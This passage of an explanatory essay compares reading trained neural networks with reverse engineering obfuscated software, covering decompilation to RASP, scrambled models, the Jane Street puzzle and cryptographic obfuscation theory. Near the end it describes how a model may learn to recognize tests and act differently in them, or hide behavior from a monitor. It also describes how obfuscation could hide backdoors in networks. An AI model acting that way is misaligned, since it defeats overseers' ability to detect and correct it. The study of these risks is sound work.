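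| 0.001 | Failed to learn |

A description such as "a two-layer network trained to add" would fit all four.

Knowing the task can also help researchers choose a mathematical tool. Earlier studies of networks that learned modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of all frequencies and suggested that the networks' method was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of the wrong Fourier transform. Under a transform suited to multiplication, the weights were sparse and the neurons fell into clear groups.

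The network had reduced multiplication to addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A researcher who didn't know the task was multiplication would have had little reason to rearrange the numbers by their exponents, and might have concluded that the network had no simple structure.

Similar methods appear outside these small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained on modular addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a general addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The circuit runs several computations in parallel that together determine the answer, though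 each is ambiguous alone.

However, an analyst can infer much less about a language model's contents from "predict the next token" than about the small network's from "add modulo 113". Researchers could look for an addition circuit in Llama because they already knew that Llama could add. The training objective is little help with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Whether a simple equivalent must exist

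A trained network has no readable original, but it might still have a simple equivalent that nobody wrote down. *Endogenous Interpretation* (Nappa, 2026), a working paper on obfuscated programs, makes this idea more precise by defining deobfuscation as finding a low-complexity program that matches the obfuscated one in the kinds of behavior the analyst chooses to observe. If the analyst observes only inputs and outputs, for example, two programs can be equivalent even if one is much slower.

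Under this definition, a program can permanently lose information such as names and types, but it must keep, in some form, whatever it needs to produce its behavior. An analyst can therefore recover `return x + x + 1` from virtualized code without learning that `x` was once called `price`.

An obfuscated program always has a fairly simple equivalent, which is the original program. A trained network has no such original, so the only guarantee is that its simplest equivalent is no more complicated than the network itself, which may have billions of weights.

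An equivalent can be impossible to find in practice even when it is guaranteed to exist. Nappa excludes cryptographic obfuscation from his theory for this reason and gives the example of a password check that stores only a hash. Jane Street's network is this kind of check. Its behavior probably amounts to "return 1 for this two-word phrase and 0 otherwise", but the phrase appears nowhere in the weights. After Alex recognized MD5, he understood the program completely but still had to guess the phrase.

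Some trained networks clearly have no simple equivalent. The network that Wang's team trained without weight decay reproduced every random label in its training data. Any program that did the same would have to contain those labels in some form, and random labels generally can't be compressed. The same may be true of a network that has learned many unrelated facts, since a faithful description of it would have to list them.

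In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested when small transformers have short equivalent programs in RASP, a family of programming languages with operations modeled on those of a transformer. They first translated each network into a program that behaved the same way, provided that one operation, layer normalization, could be replaced by a simpler one. They then removed every part of the program that made little difference to the output.

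One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The translation of a four-layer network for this task had 16,201,616 lines, which the team reduced to three. The short program counts each character's occurrences and chooses the character with the most. The translation of a one-layer network started at 56 lines and also ended at three.

The method worked mainly on networks that had learned a rule general enough to handle longer inputs than those in training. Training inputs had fewer than 50 tokens, and test inputs had 51 to 150.

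| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Of these, reduced to a short program | Did not handle longer inputs | Of these, reduced to a short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting or copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognizing patterns in strings | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that training can produce a simple program without anyone writing it. But the team counted a reduction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, so some of the short programs may only approximate the networks. The number of lines can also be misleading, because one line may contain a large table of learned numbers. When a reduction failed, Huang and colleagues think the network probably relied on a more tangled method, but they acknowledge that their technique can miss a short program that exists. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce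 to a simple program, although parts of one might.

A network can also have several simple explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behavior, and that several algorithms could match its internal states. A malware analyst faces a milder version of this problem, since many source programs compile to the same instructions, but the author wrote only one of them.

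Researchers can create a neural network that has an original program by compiling a RASP program into a transformer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses compiled networks whose weights have been converted to resemble those of trained networks. Researchers can then check an interpretability method's results against the program that someone wrote. Passing this test shows that the method can find a simple program when there is one, but an ordinary trained network may not contain one.

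## Networks made hard to read on purpose

A company that runs its language model on a rented server may not want the server's owner to read its customers' prompts. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but they slow a language model down considerably. Some developers instead shuffle or transform the numbers inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) calls this architectural obfuscation. The resulting network is hard to read both by design and as a side effect of training.

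### Renumbering a language model's vocabulary

A language model receives text as a list of numbers, one for each token. Florencio and Barton shuffled GPT-2's token numbers once and kept the new order, so that "Mary" might always become 20,431. They trained a new GPT-2-small (124 million weights) on 10 billion tokens of educational web text encoded with the shuffled numbers, and compared it with the standard GPT-2-small.

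For the comparison, they used the familiar task of completing "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They measured how much higher each model scored the right name than the wrong one on eight such sentences. They then used activation patching to find where each model held the information needed for the task.

In the standard model, the information was at the second "John" in the early layers and moved to the last token between layers 6 and 8. Later layers changed the result little. In the scrambled model, the information took the same route, but patching effects were spread over more tokens and layers, and layers 9 to 11 still altered the result. Florencio and Barton conclude that scrambling preserves the overall circuit but makes detailed analysis harder.

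The experiment gives only weak support for the claim that scrambling makes analysis harder. A token's number determines which row of a table holds its embedding, and those rows start out random. For every training run with scrambled numbers, there is an equally likely run with ordinary numbers that produces the same network with its rows in a different order. Scrambling therefore shouldn't make the circuit more diffuse. A more likely cause is that the two models learned from different text and started from different random weights. Checking this would have required a third model, trained on the same educational text with ordinary numbering.

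The paper is also inconsistent about individual attention heads. It first reports that the same heads, including heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, dominate in both models, but later reports that these two no longer have a consistent positive effect in the scrambled model. A change would be unsurprising, because the order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons.

Renumbering the tokens hides the vocabulary. Researchers label features by reading the text that activates them, and they would see only unfamiliar numbers. But the test sentences were encoded with the secret numbering, so the experiment doesn't show how an analyst without it would manage. A fixed renumbering is a substitution cipher with tokens in place of letters, and an analyst with enough encoded text could start by looking for the most common tokens. Stronger schemes also have weaknesses. Florencio and Barton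 cite an attack that recovered nearly all prompts from a model with shuffled internal activations.

### A trained network in 97 pieces

Jane Street's puzzle *I dropped a neural net* asks solvers to put the layers of a trained network back in order. Solvers receive 97 files of weights, the code for each type of layer, and 10,000 rows of data, each with 48 input values and the original network's prediction.

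The network consists of 48 blocks and a final layer. Each block adds a correction to its input, x:

```
x  →  x + W_out · max(0, W_in · x + b_in) + b_out
```

The first half of each block, W_in, turns 48 numbers into 96, and the second half, W_out, turns those 96 back into 48. Only the final layer produces a single number. Solvers can therefore tell from a piece's dimensions which of the three it is, but they still have to match the halves and order the blocks, and there are about 10¹²² ways to do that.

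Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, matched the halves by multiplying W_out by W_in for every possible pair. Each product is a table with 48 rows and 48 columns. When the halves belonged together, the numbers on its diagonal tended to be negative. Park's score divides the absolute value of the diagonal's sum by the overall size of the table, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Two invented tables with two rows each show how it works:

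| Halves | First row | Second row | Diagonal sum | Overall size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same block | −0.5, 0.1 | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| From different blocks | 0.3, −0.4 | 0.5, −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

In the puzzle, correct pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28 and wrong pairs scored between 0 and 0.58, so Park could identify all 48 pairs without running the network.

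The minus signs are a side effect of training. Deep networks train more reliably if each block, on average, keeps small changes in its input the same size. Suppose the input changes by (1, 0). The block passes this change on and adds the resulting change in its correction. If the correction changes by (0, 0.2), the total change is (1, 0.2), which has a length of about 1.02. To bring the length back to 1, the change in the correction has to point slightly backwards, as (−0.02, 0.2) does. The diagonal entries of the product measure how each input value affects the same value in the correction, so this backward push makes them negative.

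Park proved that the diagonal's sum must be negative if a block preserves size exactly on average and each hidden neuron is active half the time. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, but Park found the same pattern after training another network with the same architecture on the puzzle's data.

Another solver succeeded with a much less reliable score. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* describes a score that compares the directions W_in mainly writes to with those W_out mainly reads from. The true partner got the highest score for only 4 of the 48 input layers, and its median rank was 12th. But each layer can have only one partner, so the pairs can be chosen together to give the highest total score. Suppose layer A scores 5 with layer 1 and 6 with layer 2, while layer B scores 2 and 8. Layer 2 is A's best match, but pairing A with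 1 and B with 2 gives a total of 13, compared with 8 for the other pairing. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the assignment with the highest total, recovered all 48 pairs.

### Putting the blocks in order

Each block makes only a small correction, so exchanging two neighboring blocks barely changes the network's output. Solvers could therefore start with a rough order and improve it gradually. They took advantage of another regularity, that later blocks tend to have larger weights. Park sorted the blocks by the size of W_out, exchanged neighbors whenever this brought the predictions closer to the original ones, and continued until the error was zero. He also tried two other starting orders:

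| Starting order | Initial error | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|
| By the size of W_out | 0.0759 | 72 |
| By the average size of the block's correction | 0.0368 | 122 |
| By 1,128 trial exchanges between pairs of blocks | 0.0030 | 37 |

Park doesn't know why the order with the largest initial error needed fewer exchanges than the order by correction size. In *I dropped a neural net*, Arkved also sorted by W_out and exchanged neighbors, which reduced the error to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, effectively zero for ordinary computer arithmetic. By July 2026, Jane Street's page listed more than 100 solvers.

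Alex solved the firm's earlier puzzle, a hash function built as a neural network, partly by asking what a designer would have chosen. The designer's intentions mattered much less in this puzzle. The clues came from training, which had left each pair of halves with a recognizable relationship and made later blocks larger. "Humpty Dumpty" suggests that the puzzle would have been very difficult, perhaps impossible, with random weights.

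Jane Street could also have made these clues harder to use. Within each block, W_in and W_out list the 96 hidden neurons in the same order. If the firm had reordered the neurons separately in every piece, the products would have lost most of their diagonal pattern, and solvers would have had to match individual neurons as well as layers.

Solving the puzzle didn't make the network readable. Park tried to find out what the 48 input values represented and couldn't, and he suspects the data may be synthetic. The solvers had completely undone the scrambling, but the ordinary trained network they recovered still had all its incidental opacity.

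### Why no obfuscator can hide everything

Shuffling leaves clues in the pieces, but a better obfuscator might leave none. In the ideal case, which cryptographers call virtual black-box obfuscation, having the code would be no more useful than being able to run the program on chosen inputs. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

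Their argument uses two programs that share two long random strings, a and b:

```
lock(x):     if x equals a, return b; otherwise return 0
tester(P):   if P(a) equals b, return 1; otherwise return 0
```

The tester takes another program, P, as its input and runs it. (A full version also needs a time limit, in case P never finishes.)

Suppose Alice can send inputs to both programs but can't see their code. If a has 128 bits, she would have to guess one string out of about 3 × 10³⁸, so the lock will practically always return 0. The tester will too, because she doesn't know how to write a program that turns a into b, and she can't send the tester the lock without having the lock's code. If someone replaced the lock with a program that always returns 0, she wouldn't notice.

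Bob has obfuscated copies of both programs. He gives the lock to the tester and gets 1, whereas he would get 0 if he had the dummy program instead of the lock. He doesn't need to understand the code, and no obfuscation can stop him, because the obfuscated programs must still behave like the originals. Bob can therefore learn something from the code that Alice can't learn by querying the programs.

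This argument also applies to an obfuscator that handles one program at a time, because a single program can contain both parts and a switch that selects between them. Barak and colleagues also constructed programs whose complete source code can be recovered from any equivalent version but is practically impossible to recover by querying the program.

The theorem is of limited help to reverse engineers because it shows only that some programs can't be hidden perfectly. The researchers describe their own examples as "somewhat contrived", and an obfuscator could still hide a great deal about most programs. Cryptographers can hide some simple programs well, such as one that checks for a single password.

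### Hiding which version someone started with

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient test should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A test is efficient if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the program.

The two small networks from the opening section give the same outputs but use different hidden neurons. If someone described both as logic circuits of the same size and obfuscated them, an inspector could still learn what they compute by trying all four inputs. But no efficient test could determine which hidden neurons the original network had, which is the kind of question interpretability researchers ask.

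This kind of obfuscation doesn't protect information that a program's outputs reveal. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives the example of a program that returns a credit card number when its input is 0. Anyone can get the number by running the obfuscated version with input 0. But if the number appears only in a comment, the obfuscated version shouldn't reveal it, because the program would behave the same with a different comment.

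The definition doesn't directly require the output to be confusing. An obfuscator could list all programs of the original's size in a fixed order and return the first one that behaves the same way as the original. It would then return the same output for any two equivalent programs of the same size, which satisfies the definition. The search would take far too long in practice, and its output might be easy to read.

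Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would be, in a certain sense, as good as any other. Suppose another obfuscator hides some fact about a program. Applying the indistinguishability obfuscator to that obfuscator's output can't reveal the fact, since anyone with the output could do the same. If the original program is padded to the size of that output and run through the indistinguishability obfuscator directly, no efficient test can tell the two results apart, so the direct result hides the fact too.

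For years, nobody knew how to build an efficient obfuscator of this kind. Researchers proposed the first candidate in 2013, but it required enormous computing resources. Barak reports that an early implementation turned a circuit of 16 two-input OR gates into 31 gigabytes of data. Researchers have since improved the theory, but these obfuscators still require too many resources to be practical.

### Extending the theory to neural networks

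*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for logic circuits, it is also possible for neural networks. The proof translates a network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and translates the result back into a network. In theory, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer could use such methods to hide behavior from every efficient inspector, even one who has all the weights.

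Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa still described constructions based on this kind of obfuscation as "far from practical" in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026). They add that even the honest networks in the 2024 result must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them less natural than ordinary trained networks. The theorem therefore shows that a network can be unreadable in principle, but it isn't evidence that today's language models are.

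### How hard it is to find a circuit

Interpretability researchers also face difficult search problems in networks that nobody has obfuscated. They often try to find the smallest part of a network that produces a given behavior. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers can't test them all.

A clever method might avoid this exhaustive search. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether one could exist for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention. They defined many versions of the search, such as looking for a part that is sufficient to produce a behavior or one whose removal would destroy it. Many of these versions are intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science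 is false. Some remain intractable even when the network or circuit is restricted, or when an approximate answer is enough, but more modest searches can be fast.

These are worst-case results. To show that a problem is hard, theorists typically take another problem they already believe is hard and encode it in a specially constructed network. Any fast method that worked on all networks would then solve the other problem too. The proof doesn't show how often training produces such networks. Moser's team faced the same limitation when it used 3SAT to hide constants in malware.

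Jane Street's shuffled network shows that the number of possible arrangements can be a misleading measure of difficulty. It had 10¹²², but the solution in "Humpty Dumpty" can be reproduced with three and a half minutes of GPU time on a cheap desktop computer. Training had left regularities that made this network easy to reassemble, so solvers didn't need a method that would work on every collection of layers.

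The circuits inside a trained network may be harder to find than the puzzle's solution. Solvers could check their answer against the original predictions, but a researcher who finds one small circuit usually can't tell whether a smaller one exists. The complexity results are still a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast method guaranteed to work on every network. Researchers will probably have to rely on methods that exploit the regularities of trained networks and sometimes fail.

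### Adaptation to analysts

When analysts find a way to read malware, its developers change their programs, which can make the analysts' method stop working. Some chose encryption keys that kept entropy below the usual threshold, and developers of virtualization obfuscators removed the central loop that analysis tools searched for.

A trained network doesn't change when researchers publish an analysis of it. When Anthropic's researchers published their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's weights stayed the same, so the graphs remained as accurate as before. A later model may need new methods because it is larger or has a different architecture, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for evading the old ones.

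Training can lead a model to conceal what it does if the reward depends on what an observer sees. A model that earns more reward by behaving differently in tests than elsewhere can learn to recognize tests. A model trained to avoid setting off a monitor can learn to hide the unwanted behavior instead of stopping it.

The resulting opacity is still incidental, because the developers don't intend to frustrate an analyst, but it hinders the monitor much as a malware author's countermeasures would.

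The same problem can affect a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a question before answering. In September 2026, OpenAI said it keeps the chain of thought hidden from its automated graders. A grader that sees only the answer can't penalize a model for writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, so the grader gives the model no direct incentive to leave such statements out. Some indirect pressure may remain because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.
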